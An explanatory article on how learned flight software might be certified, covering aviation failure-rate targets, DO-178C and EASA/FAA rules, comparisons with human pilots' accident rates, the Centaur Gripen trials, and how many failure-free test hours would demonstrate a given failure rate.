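# How much simulated and real testing would show that learned flight software is more competent than human pilots?

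## How is flight software approved, and what changes when it is learned?

Flight software is the code that helps fly an aircraft. It holds headings and altitudes, moves the control surfaces, warns of other traffic and, on many airliners, can land in fog. Programmers have written nearly all of it as explicit rules. Learned flight software instead gets its behaviour from training, either on recorded examples or through practice in a simulator. The result is usually a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose numbers a training program has adjusted. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, list taxiing, vision-based take-off and landing, collision avoidance and the inner loops of flight control among the uses engineers have explored.

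Aviation authorities approve conventional software by checking how people specified, wrote and tested it, but this method is poorly suited to trained networks. One proposed substitute is to fly the software for more simulated hours, through more faults and emergencies, than human pilots have ever experienced, and to count the failures. To judge that proposal, readers need to know what evidence authorities accept today and why they do not already count software failures.

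### Failure conditions and the one-in-a-billion target

To get a large aircraft approved, engineers first list its possible failure conditions, such as "loss of all pitch control" or "wrong altitude on both pilots' displays", and sort them by severity. They consider the software later. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) define five severity classes in rule 25.1309 and its guidance, and set a target probability for each class except "no safety effect".

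| Class | Effect of the failure | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, a little more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Much smaller margins, much more work, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | The crew may no longer cope; serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
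| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

The last figure comes from a rough calculation. Accident records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth caused by aircraft systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they limited all system failures together to one serious accident in ten million hours. They then assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an airliner has about a hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the limit equally among them, which allows each condition once in a billion hours. At that rate, an aircraft flying continuously would meet a given condition about once in 114,000 years.

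No single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, as Annighoefer, Reinhart and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Concept of an Autonomic Avionics Platform and the Resulting Software*. They put realistic hardware failure rates at about one in 100,000 hours, which is ten thousand times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure condition. Manufacturers use redundancy to meet the limit. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion.

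The multiplication works because hardware units fail at random and independently of each other. But three computers running the same program contain the same mistake, and an input that triggers it in one triggers it in all three at once. Running extra copies of a program therefore doesn't protect against its design errors.

The figure of a billion applies to large airliners. Small uncrewed aircraft are at the other end of what the FAA calls the safety continuum. For these aircraft, the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* accepts that level D may be appropriate even for systems whose failure could lead to loss of control.

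### Development assurance

Authorities approve flight software based on how rigorously its developers specified, built and checked it, an approach called development assurance. The standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which RTCA publishes in the US and EUROCAE publishes in Europe as ED-12C. A safety assessment assigns each piece of software a level from A to E, according to the worst failure condition it could contribute to. Under DO-178C, the developer must meet 71 objectives for level A software, 26 for level D and none for level E.

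For a stall warning, the high-level requirement might be that the warning sounds when the aircraft is in the air and its speed falls below a given margin. Developers break this down into low-level requirements precise enough to code from, then write the source code. At every step they record links in both directions, a practice called traceability, so that a reviewer can follow each requirement to its code and tests, and each line of code back to a requirement. A line that can't be traced to a requirement is a concern because it may do something nobody asked for.

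Developers also derive the tests from the requirements. After running the tests, they measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercised. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For the decision "slow and airborne", three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only "slow" false, and one with only "airborne" false. Code that the tests never reach points to a gap in the requirements or the tests, or to an unintended function.

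No one assigns the software a failure rate in this process. Safety engineers include hardware failure rates in their calculations, but level A approval does not mean that anyone has measured the software at less than one failure in a billion hours. Annighoefer and colleagues explain that nobody can feasibly verify such rates by experience, so avionics safety relies on a "rigid and audited development process" together with formal safety assessment. This argument is indirect, because no one has derived the one-in-a-billion rate from the 71 objectives. Confidence in the objectives comes largely from the good record of aircraft that carry software built this way, and that software was written by people and could be read by others.

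### What learning breaks

A very small network is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose it helps to hold an altitude. Its inputs are the height error *e*, in hundreds of feet and positive when the aircraft is too low, and the climb rate *v*, in hundreds of feet per minute. Two intermediate units, or neurons, feed a pitch command in degrees, positive for nose up:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; 0.8e - 0.5v + 0.1)$$

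$$h_2 = \max(0,\; -0.7e + 0.6v + 0.2)$$

$$\text{pitch} = 1.2h_1 - 0.8h_2 + 0.1$$

A training program, rather than an engineer, set these nine numbers: six weights and three biases, which are the numbers that stand alone. It started from random values and adjusted them until the software gave the right commands on the training examples. Meeting the requirement "hold the selected altitude within 50 feet" depends on all nine numbers together, and no single number implements it. If an inspector asks why one weight is 0.6 and not 0.5, the only explanation is that training ended with that value.

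Suppose a test puts the aircraft 100 feet too low and flying level, so *e* is 1 and *v* is 0. The first neuron gives 0.9, the second gives 0, and the command is 1.18 degrees nose up, which is sensible. The code is a short loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative results with zero. This single test runs every line of it. It also exercises both outcomes of the loop's one decision, whether a result is negative, because the first neuron's result is positive and the second's is negative before it is replaced with zero. Structural coverage is therefore complete, even by the level A measure.

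Coverage does not distinguish this network from one in which the 0.6 is changed to −0.6, because the same test gives 1.18 degrees and full coverage for both. But the two networks behave differently when the aircraft is 100 feet too high and climbing at 500 feet per minute. The original commands about 3 degrees nose down, while the altered one commands 0.1 degrees nose up, and the aircraft keeps climbing away from its target altitude.

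The same thing happens in real networks, which have thousands of weights or far more. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which "a single randomly picked test input" achieved full code coverage. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, of the helicopter makers Leonardo and Airbus and the avionics company Collins Aerospace, explain why in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They write that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so the classical coverage measures can't distinguish thorough testing from poor testing.

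Developers can fit a network into DO-178C to a limited extent. One option is to treat the weights as a configuration file, which the standard permits. But developers must then verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents, and Dmitriev and colleagues consider that impossible for a large network. They instead declare the trained network to be the low-level requirements, which makes turning it into code ordinary work. The standard has no objectives for low-level requirements at level D, so the missing links do not breach any objective at that level. The approach does not extend to level C and above, where those objectives apply.

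Failure analysis is also harder for learned components. Engineers normally go through a component's possible failures one by one and work out the effect of each. The FAA warns that a learned component's anomalous behaviour "may not be identified, or even identifiable", and suggests "extensive stress testing" of the component, along with further tests of the system and the whole aircraft. Reviewers can read conventional code and use tests to confirm what it does, but testing is the main way to find out how a network behaves.

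All this concerns networks whose weights stay fixed in service. The FAA calls them "learned" and distinguishes them from "learning" systems, which keep changing in operation and which it treats as a research topic. A manufacturer may use flight data to train an improved version, but each new version has to go through safety assurance again. Test hours therefore apply only to the version tested.

### Labelled data and trial and error

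Two kinds of training matter here, and they produce different evidence. In supervised learning, the developer has labelled data, which are inputs paired with right answers, such as camera images paired with the true position of the runway. The training program adjusts the network's weights until its answers come close to the labels. The developer keeps some labelled examples out of training, and the error on these shows how well the network does on new inputs. Each test example can be scored instantly because its correct answer is known.

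Reinforcement learning does not train software on a list of right answers. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) describes it as a trial-and-error process in which the software takes actions, observes what follows and receives a reward signal. For a flight controller, the reward might rise while the aircraft stays on its path and drop sharply when it stalls or hits the ground. The software crashes constantly in early attempts, so it has to train in a simulator, and the finished controller may depend on the simulator's errors. This is one source of the simulation gap, the difference between what happens in the simulator and what would happen in the aircraft.

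A controller's actions also change the inputs it gets next. A slightly wrong command on approach may do no harm for half a minute and then leave the aircraft too fast to land. Testers therefore have to judge learned controllers over whole flights rather than command by command, so they measure the evidence in hours.

### Simulated hours and what they have to match

A simulated hour is one hour of flight time inside a simulation, however little real time it takes to compute. The volume proposal is attractive because simulated hours accumulate quickly. A thousand computers, each running a simulation at a hundred times real speed, produce 100,000 simulated hours every real hour, and a billion in under fourteen months.

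Of those hours, only the test hours, which are flown with the finished software, are evidence for a claim about it. During training, the training program keeps changing the weights until the software does well on the training hours, so good results on them are expected. The claim also needs a confidence level, which limits how often the test procedure would pass software that is worse than claimed. At 95 percent, that happens at most one time in twenty.

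The hours must also resemble the flying that the software will do, in two respects. First, they must cover the range of places, weather, traffic, aircraft states and tasks for which the developer seeks approval, which the standards call the "operational design domain". A thousand hours over flat land in daylight are no evidence of how the software will perform at mountain airports at night.

The other is frequency. The operational profile is how often each situation occurs in real service, and random testing measures the failure rate in service only if it follows that profile. Suppose a landing program fails in one of every 100 strong crosswinds and never otherwise, and one landing in 500 has a strong crosswind. In service it will fail once in 50,000 landings. A test that puts a strong crosswind into half its landings will show one failure in 200. That test is excellent for finding the fault,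 but its raw failure rate is 250 times too high. The rate can also be too low, which is more dangerous, if the simulation leaves out a situation that pilots meet.

Developers can test in several settings, and each step closer to the real aircraft allows less testing. In desktop simulation, the flight program, the aircraft, its sensors and the air around it all run as software on ordinary computers. This is the only setting where billions of hours of testing are conceivable. Next, developers run the compiled program on the type of processor that will fly. This step matters for neural networks because, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, they are trained on powerful machines, often in programming languages unsuited to aircraft, and moving them to a small embedded computer can introduce subtle discrepancies.

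Hardware-in-the-loop testing comes next. Engineers connect the real flight computer, and often real actuators, to a simulator that feeds it artificial sensor signals. The hardware runs in real time, so each rig gives one hour of flight per hour. The rig is well suited to fault injection, which means deliberately causing a failure, such as a frozen sensor or a lost engine, to see how the software responds. Flight test comes last. It adds real air and vibration, but the campaign for a new airliner runs to a few thousand hours, and test pilots cannot safely try every emergency. Authorities qualify pilot-training simulators by comparing them with flight data, but that qualification is for training people and does not establish what simulator tests can prove about software.

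### The rules at the end of 2026

EASA (2026) sorts uses of AI by how much the human hands over. Level 0 software processes information with no link to a decision, Level 1 software assists a person, and Level 2 software acts under human oversight. Level 3 is "advanced automation", with limited or no human intervention in real time. Software that takes over the pilot's job belongs to Level 3. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* divides this level into 3A, where a human can still override the software, and 3B, where nobody can. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035 and expects Level 3B in 2050.

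These levels measure authority and are separate from the software levels A to E, which measure the harm a failure could do. A developer has to satisfy both.

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the rules prepare the industry for Levels 1 and 2 and cover both supervised learning and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabeled data. EASA told Halldale that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and rules out continuous learning in safety-related systems. Developers must also define the operating conditions and use data that "accurately represent the conditions under which the system will operate".

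AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported a three-month comment period, but EASA kept it open until 10 March 2026. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to apply the general framework to each area of aviation. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet answered the comments on the first proposal or issued the second.

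In the meantime, EASA handles projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for features that the existing rules do not cover. One example is *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* (2022). The technical content comes from EASA's concept papers, which set out what the agency expects, but EASA says the 2024 edition is not "definitive or detailed guidance". According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only networks from offline supervised learning, and none at level A or B.

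On 3 June 2026 EASA (2026) released its newest concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, for comment until 12 August. Its scope is much wider, adding reinforcement learning and Level 3, which includes operations where the human user is remote or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), a blogger's account of the opening chapters, describes several ideas relevant to the volume proposal. EASA accepts that nobody can exhaustively verify a learned system, and it treats the declared operating conditions as a "proxy" for the lost traceability. It allows "shadow operations", in which the system runs to gather real-world data. It would also let a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall drop one assurance level, unless the system's failure could be catastrophic. A comparison with human pilots would therefore carry some weight, but not in the catastrophic cases, where it would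 matter most.

EASA's conference paper covers the whole framework and the evidence that authorities should look for, but gives no number of test hours, simulated or real. Its criterion for validation evidence is whether it covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions". The FAA also gives no figure for its "extensive stress testing". In its concept papers, EASA does ask for quantified limits on how much worse a network may perform on new inputs, called generalisation bounds, but Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that developers have no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting the objectives. A company would therefore have to negotiate how much its simulated hours count as evidence, however many it had.

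The industry's own standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, is late. A joint committee of EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE has been writing it since 2019, and it is meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C did for ordinary code. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, with some 1,800 comments from the first ballot still to resolve. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's page, now lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The first issue covers only supervised learning with fixed weights, up to level C. Reinforcement learning is left to a second issue, and the study of what is missing for it is not due until the end of June 2027.

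The FAA works project by project. A company proposes an application, and the two sides agree on the evidence in an "issue paper" for that case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early success, the Recommended Cruise Level function from Collins Aerospace, which uses a compact neural network to suggest efficient altitudes to the pilot. The network replaces an algorithm that needed heavy computation. Collins chose this function because little could go wrong, since it is level D and the pilot makes the decision. The company documented the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper accepting this kind of evidence. Although the network was only a small part of a larger program, the FAA did not relax the assurance requirements for it.

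The FAA is also concerned that the draft standard focuses too much on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished product. In meetings with industry, the agency has described characteristics that it expects developers to turn into requirements and then demonstrate on the deployed system. These include the expected error in use, the sensitivity of the output to small changes in the input, and a quantitative statement of statistical confidence. This approach relies much more on measurement than DO-178C traditionally has, although Bezzecchi and colleagues report no threshold for any of these characteristics. A learned controller whose failure could cause the loss of an airliner would need level A, and neither the FAA nor EASA has yet agreed on guidance for that level.

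## What would it mean to be more competent than human pilots?

There is no official number of hours to aim at, so developers can measure learned flight software against human pilots instead. A claim that the software has gone "beyond human experience" can mean that it has flown more hours than one pilot flies in a career, or more than all crews combined. It can also mean that the software has fewer accidents than crews have in the same conditions, which is the only one of the three meanings that concerns competence.

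The other two are easy to meet. An airline pilot who flies 700 hours a year for 30 years retires with 21,000 hours. The thousand computers in the earlier example would log that many in 13 minutes. According to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), crews of large commercial jets flew a combined 1,969 million hours and made 998 million departures between 1959 and the end of 2025, excluding Soviet, Russian and Chinese designs. The same computers would need about 27 months to log as many hours.

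But those jets also had 645 fatal accidents, or 33 per 100 million hours. Suppose a program flies two billion simulated hours and crashes 650 times. It would have more experience than everyone who has ever flown a jet airliner combined, but its accident rate would be more than four times that of airlines today. Flight hours are evidence of skill only when someone counts what went wrong during them and compares that with how often things go wrong for human pilots on the same flights.

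Logged hours also understate what a pilot knows. A new first officer has probably never lost an engine on take-off, but has practised handling this many times in a simulator, following a procedure that the industry refined after other pilots' accidents.

### The human accident rate per flight hour

The usual source for the accident rate of human pilots is IATA, the airlines' trade association. It counted 51 accidents on 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million flights. The most common were tail strikes, landing gear trouble, runway excursions and damage on the ground, and eight of the 51 were fatal. The rate varies a lot from year to year, so the five-year figure is more useful. From 2021 to 2025, there was one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights.

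Simulator tests produce hours, so this rate needs converting. The jets in Boeing's count flew 78.3 million hours on 33.1 million departures in 2025, which makes an average flight 2.37 hours long. Then

$$\frac{1}{5.6\text{ million flights}\times 2.37\text{ hours per flight}}\approx 7.5\times 10^{-8}\text{ per hour}$$

That is 7.5 fatal accidents per 100 million flight hours, or one in about 13 million hours.

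The conversion is rough because IATA includes turboprops, which fly shorter routes, and Boeing doesn't. If the average flight were 2.2 hours, the rate would be 8.1. Chance adds more uncertainty than the conversion does. The five-year rate is based on only about 31 fatal accidents, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5 to 11.

The choice of aircraft and years matters even more. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* reports a ten-year average of 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights for the newest generation of jets, which have fly-by-wire controls that keep the aircraft within safe limits. The table puts this figure and several others on the same scale, assuming 2.37 hours per flight where the source counts flights.

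| Accidents counted | Source | Per 100 million flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| All airline accidents, 2025 | IATA | 56 |
| Fatal, large jets, 1959–2025 | Boeing | 33 |
| Fatal, jets and turboprops, 2021–2025 | IATA | 7.5 |
| Fatal, large jets, 2025 | Boeing | 3.8 |
| Fatal, newest generation of jets, ten-year average | Airbus | 1.7 |

Some of the spread arises because the sources count different accidents. IATA includes the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, but both manufacturers leave it out because investigators have not yet classified its cause. The aircraft was a Boeing 787, one of the newest generation, so the figure in the bottom row would rise if Airbus counted the crash.

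A developer who wants to beat "the human rate" can therefore choose among targets, some many times harder to meet than others. The 7.5 figure is a reasonable middle choice for airline flying as a whole, but even that takes about 40 million failure-free hours to demonstrate.

Software could be safer than today's crews and still fall far short of what authorities require of a single system on a large airliner. If they treated a fatal mistake by the software as one catastrophic failure condition, the developer would have to keep such mistakes below one per billion flight hours. Fatal accidents from all causes combined are now 75 times more frequent than that.

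### What the rate leaves out about pilots

The accident rate depends on crews, aircraft, maintenance, airports and air traffic control. IATA found that airport facilities, such as rigid obstacles close to a runway, contributed to 16 percent of the accidents in 2025. The crew's share is hard to isolate because an accident usually has several causes. Crews also use autopilots, collision warnings and many other tools, so the baseline for human pilots already includes a good deal of software.

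Accident rates vary widely between operators. Over five years, airlines registered in Africa had 9.37 accidents per million flights and those in North Asia had 0.18, a ratio of about fifty. In 2025, IATA's member airlines had 0.72 per million and other airlines had 3.09. These gaps reflect differences in aircraft, runways, weather and radar coverage, as well as any difference in pilot skill. Learned flight software on new jets at a well-run airline could therefore have an accident rate well below the world average and still be worse than the crews it replaced.

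An average over flight hours also hides which parts of a flight take the most skill. Boeing estimates that cruise takes 57 percent of the time on a 1.5-hour flight and landing takes 1 percent, yet 10 percent of fatal accidents from 2016 to 2025 happened in cruise and 35 percent in landing. Fatal accidents are therefore roughly 200 times as frequent per hour of landing as per hour of cruise. A company that simulates long-haul flights will accumulate hours quickly, but most of those hours will test its software only in cruise.

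The most serious omission is the accidents that pilots prevent. A crash leads to an official report, but when a crew notices and corrects a wrong altitude setting, usually nobody records it. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) investigated this gap for NASA by interviewing airline pilots and tower controllers about how they prevent problems, then looking for the same behaviour in recorded flight data. In some recordings, the crew reset the speed or slowed the descent early and so avoided being too fast at 1,000 feet. Airlines' safety programmes are designed to detect flights that are too fast, so they would miss these. The pilots saw little reason to report such actions because they considered adapting to small disturbances part of the job.

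Accident data leave out the accidents that people prevented. Holbrook and colleagues at NASA compare this gap to a problem from the Second World War. Engineers wanted to add armour where returning bombers had the most bullet holes, until the statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that aircraft hit elsewhere had not come back. Analysts have implicated human error in up to 80 percent of aircraft accidents, and advocates of automation have used that figure to argue for a smaller human role. Without also knowing how many accidents people prevented, the NASA team writes, any predicted safety level for autonomous aircraft is "incomplete and inherently suspect".

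*Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, 2019), a talk from the same year, gives a rough count of the malfunctions that crews handle. Crews deal with an aircraft malfunction on about 20 percent of normal flights, or 48.8 million of 244 million departures. The same departures produced 388 accidents. If human error played a part in 80 percent of those, or about 310, crews handled some 157,000 malfunctions for every accident involving human error.

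ALPA, the main pilots' union in the US, cites the number in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024). Its British counterpart, BALPA, adds that the true figure is probably much higher, because the estimate counts only malfunctions. The number should be treated with caution, because both unions have an interest in keeping two pilots in the cockpit and because handling a malfunction doesn't always prevent an accident. Often the fault is a failed sensor with two working spares, and the crew just reads a checklist and makes a log entry.

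The comparison depends on what fraction of malfunctions would have ended in a crash without a competent crew, and nobody knows that fraction. Suppose it is one in 10,000. Then crews prevent a fatal accident on one flight in 50,000, or about 110 for each one that happens. Suppose also that the software replacing them never makes a human mistake, which removes at most 80 percent of today's accidents, but fails to prevent one in a hundred of the accidents that crews now prevent. Those failures add more accidents than the software removes, and the total rises by about a third. If the fraction is instead one in a million, crews prevent only about one accident for each that happens, and the same failure rate has little effect on the total. Both fractions are invented, but the available data can't rule out either, and they lead to opposite conclusions about whether to replace the crew.

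Researchers have not measured how well crews handle malfunctions in a way that would allow a comparison with software. Chandra, Sparko and Kendra (2023) examined 20 confidential pilot reports and five accident investigations for the FAA in *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures, Malfunctions, and Systems Not Functioning as Expected*. They confirmed that pilots meet malfunctions regularly and found that one of the harder decisions is when to stop diagnosing a fault and start planning to land somewhere else. Experience clearly helped in the accidents they reviewed, although the FAA had picked those accidents as pertinent examples. They chose to describe the crews' responses as sequences of actions and decisions, without attaching numbers to them. If a developer reported that its software handled 99.9 percent of simulated hydraulic failures, there would be no equivalent figure for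 human crews.

EASA faced a similar problem when it studied manufacturers' proposal to let one pilot fly the cruise alone while the other rested. It concluded in 2025 that, with today's cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that this was as safe as having two pilots at the controls. A lone pilot may fall ill or doze off, a colleague woken in an emergency needs time before they can think clearly, and in the meantime nobody is cross-checking. Accident statistics don't measure how much a second pilot helps in these ways. The proposal kept two qualified pilots on board, so it was a much smaller change than replacing the crew with software.

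A fairer test would give crews and software the same simulated flights, in the same aircraft with the same faults, and count the outcomes for both. This would measure their relative competence, but it would need many crews because people fly simulators in real time. Crews in a simulator also expect something to break, which probably makes them more alert than they would be on a real overnight flight.

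### Centaur's training hours and test hours

Centaur, an air-combat program made by the German defence company Helsing, is a good example for judging claims about hours. It learned to fight through reinforcement learning against copies of itself in simulation. In 2025 it flew a real fighter, Saab's Gripen E, over the Baltic Sea.

Saab (2025) reports three flights, the first on 28 May and the third on 3 June. In the third, Centaur flew against a real Gripen D with a human pilot. The team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and sometimes cut off the aircraft's data from command and control. Centaur manoeuvred the Gripen E and signalled to its pilot when to fire at an opponent beyond visual range. The weapons were simulated, and according to Helsing (2025) a safety pilot could take back control at any time. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft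 flies with 'Centaur'* reports instead that the first two sorties were "conducted via a simulator". The accounts may differ because only the opponent was simulated in those two.

The Gripen's design limited how much could go wrong. Felstead (2025), in *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing's Centaur AI*, explains that Saab keeps software like Centaur completely separate from the flight control system. Centaur could command a hard turn, but conventional software still moved the control surfaces. In Army Recognition's *Saab tests AI-controlled Gripen E fighter jet against human pilot* (2025), Saab's Marcus Wandt, who flew one of the sorties, says that Centaur used the full range of permitted manoeuvres without exceeding the aircraft's limits.

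Claims about how much experience the agent had vary. Antoine Bordes, Helsing's vice-president for AI, told reporters that the agent in the third flight had flown "around 50 years of the equivalent pilot years" in a few hours, according to Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets*. Army Recognition gives a figure of more than 500,000 simulated hours without naming a speaker, and GovConExec credits that figure to Helsing's website. A month later, Stephanie Lingemann, who directs Helsing's work on aircraft, told the *Financial Times* that Centaur had gained the equivalent of a million flight hours in 72 hours, as ZME Science reported. Khomenko's *Company Supplying Drones to Ukraine Is Now Powering Europe's First AI Fighter* compares this with the 5,000 hours an average fighter pilot flies in a career.

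These figures may be less inconsistent than they look. Fifty years of nonstop flying is 438,000 hours, close to the half million. But a fighter pilot with a 5,000-hour career logs perhaps 200 hours a year, or 10,000 hours over 50 years. Bordes did not specify which kind of year, so the remark could mean either amount. The million hours may refer to a later or longer training run. By June 2026, Helsing's product page, *Autonomous air dominance*, claimed "human-level performance in air combat" but gave no hours.

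All of these are training hours, including the early stretch in which Centaur could barely fly, so they describe how Helsing made the software rather than how well it flies. Helsing tested the agent on simulated Gripen data before the flights, according to The War Zone's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025), but the published accounts give no number of test hours. The public record of real flight covers at most three sorties, compared with the million hours of training.

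Bordes also called the ability to change and update the model one of the project's key successes, and Saab says it can install updates within days. This is an advantage for a fighter that has to keep up with an enemy, but every update resets the count of test hours to zero.

*KI-Pilot schlägt menschliche Piloten* (2026) describes a more relevant comparison, which Helsing demonstrated for Germany's digital minister in September 2026. Two experienced pilots, a former German military flyer who had long worked as a test pilot and a former member of the Mexican air force, fought Centaur in a simulator and lost several times. Unlike a count of training hours, this compares software with people on the same task. It also requires few trials, since five wins in five independent fights would be enough to show with 95 percent confidence that Centaur beats such opponents more than half the time.

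A handful of fights is enough to compare combat skill because wins and losses are both common, but it gives almost no information about fatal accidents, which are rare. A program could win every engagement and still crash once every thousand flight hours. An air force might accept that rate in an uncrewed jet, such as the one Helsing plans to fly for the first time in 2027, but it would be about 13,000 times the airline rate.

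### Licensing software like a pilot

It seems odd that 1,500 hours are enough for a person if three flights and a million hours of practice are not enough for software. New captains do not have to show 40 million hours without a crash. The international minimum for an airline transport pilot licence, which a pilot needs to captain an airliner, is 1,500 hours, plus written examinations, a flight test and a medical. Some countries require more, and the US also requires 1,000 hours of airline or similar experience before a pilot takes command.

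Completing 1,500 hours without a fatal accident is not statistical proof that a pilot is good. A pilot who averaged 7.5 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, a thousand times the airline average, would still have about an 89 percent chance of reaching 1,500 hours without a fatal accident.

Authorities accept a passed examination as evidence that a human pilot is competent because they already know a great deal about people. Millions of flights by earlier pilots, trained and examined in much the same way, show how pilots who pass usually perform. A new captain has also spent years flying beside other captains, flies with a second pilot who can object, returns to the simulator for regular checks, and will be on board if anything goes wrong. A captain's bad habit endangers only the flights that captain commands, whereas a fault in learned flight software is present in every aircraft that uses the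 software, and the same weather could trigger it in several of them at around the same time.

Some researchers nevertheless want to license software along similar lines. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the US government, has proposed this, engineers in Stuttgart have proposed an "AI flight school", and the journal *Science Robotics* published an article on the subject in 2026. One attraction is that examiners already judge human pilots without being able to read their brains, and trained networks are opaque in roughly the same way. Flight examinations also already define the tasks, such as handling an engine failure on take-off or an approach in crosswind, and the tolerances for passing. Privileges can also grow in steps. A student flies with an instructor, then alone in good weather, and later earns ratings for flying on instruments and for particular aircraft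 types. Software could begin with cargo flights on a few routes with a safety pilot aboard, and be allowed to carry passengers or fly in worse weather after a record of good service.

Software is in some ways easier to test than a person. A human pilot flies an engine failure once or twice in front of the examiner, while software can fly it 10,000 times with different winds, weights and runway lengths, and the examiner can repeat the whole series after every update. Because all copies of the software are identical, one examination covers the fleet, provided the hardware and aircraft are the same.

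Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of driverless cars, objects that such examinations presuppose human judgement. A driving test covers a few manoeuvres on a few streets, sampling the skills that people often lack. It works tolerably well because the examiner can assume that anyone old enough to take it knows what a child chasing a ball is about to do, and will be careful around things that look strange. An examiner can't assume this of a trained network. Flight examiners would not think to test whether a human candidate can cope with tyres lying on a runway, but ZME Science mentions that these can be enough to confuse a computer vision system.

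The small altitude-holding network described earlier could pass its test even with one weight badly wrong. Human candidates have faults too, but they rarely pass a test on being too low without also having some idea what to do when they are too high.

Ten thousand repetitions partly answer this objection. They would certainly have exposed the bad altitude network if some had started above the target height. They are less likely to expose the problem with the tyres, because someone has to put tyres in the simulator first, and examiners base their lists on a century of seeing how people fail. Software needs a different list, long enough that passing it is evidence of competence in situations not on it. A licence would then require much the same evidence as any other form of approval.

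The supervised apprenticeship is the more convincing part of the proposal. A safety pilot who watches learned flight software for a year will sometimes take over, and the aircraft can record each takeover along with what the software was about to do. Investigators could then replay those moments in a simulator without the takeover and see which would have ended badly. That would give them a count of rescues, which nobody has managed to get for human crews.

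## How many failure-free hours would demonstrate a given failure rate?

No amount of testing can show that learned flight software has a failure rate of zero. Software that crashes once every two million hours on average would still have about a 60 percent chance of completing a million simulated hours without a crash. However, a long enough test can rule out any particular rate above zero, and the required length is simple to calculate.

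### The 3/r rule

A network with fixed weights gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, so it may seem odd to speak of its failure rate. The randomness comes from the weather, traffic and sensor noise that determine the inputs. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, build a simple model on this idea. A program reads its inputs *K* times an hour and has a small probability *p* of failing each time. Its chance of getting through *t* hours without a failure is then

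$$(1-p)^{Kt}\approx e^{-Kpt}=e^{-rt}$$

where *r* = *Kp* is the failure rate per hour. Flight control software reads its inputs ten or more times a second, which is at least 36,000 times an hour. A limit of one failure in a billion hours therefore allows at most one failure in about 36 trillion readings.

At 95 percent confidence, software that fails at the limiting rate *r* may pass the test no more than 5 percent of the time. Setting the chance of no failures to 0.05 gives

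$$t=\frac{\ln 20}{r}\approx\frac{3}{r}$$

For a failure rate of *r* per hour, 95 percent confidence takes ln(20)/*r*, or about 3/*r*, failure-free hours, and 99 percent confidence takes ln(100)/*r*, or about 4.6/*r*. To show with 95 percent confidence that software fails less than once in 1,000 hours, a developer needs about 3,000 failure-free hours. The flight tests of a new airliner could provide roughly that many if nothing went wrong.

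The probability that the software is good enough depends on both the test result and how good the software was likely to be before the test, so passing at 95 percent confidence does not make that probability 95 percent.

The calculation assumes that the failure rate is constant, that the outcome of one hour does not affect the next, and that situations occur as often in the test as they will in service. It also assumes that nobody changes the software during the test and that the testers notice every failure.

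### Hours for three claims

IATA (2026) reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, which works out at about one per 13 million flight hours. The table gives the test hours needed to show that software matches this rate, is ten times better, or meets the limit for a single catastrophic failure condition on an airliner.

| Claim | No failures, 95% | One failure, 95% | Two failures, 95% | No failures, 99% |
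|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the human fatal-accident rate | 40 million | 63 million | 84 million | 61 million |
| Ten times better than the human rate | 400 million | 630 million | 840 million | 610 million |
| Less than one failure in a billion hours | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 6.3 billion | 4.6 billion |

The uncertainty in the human rate puts the 40 million anywhere between 27 and 60 million.

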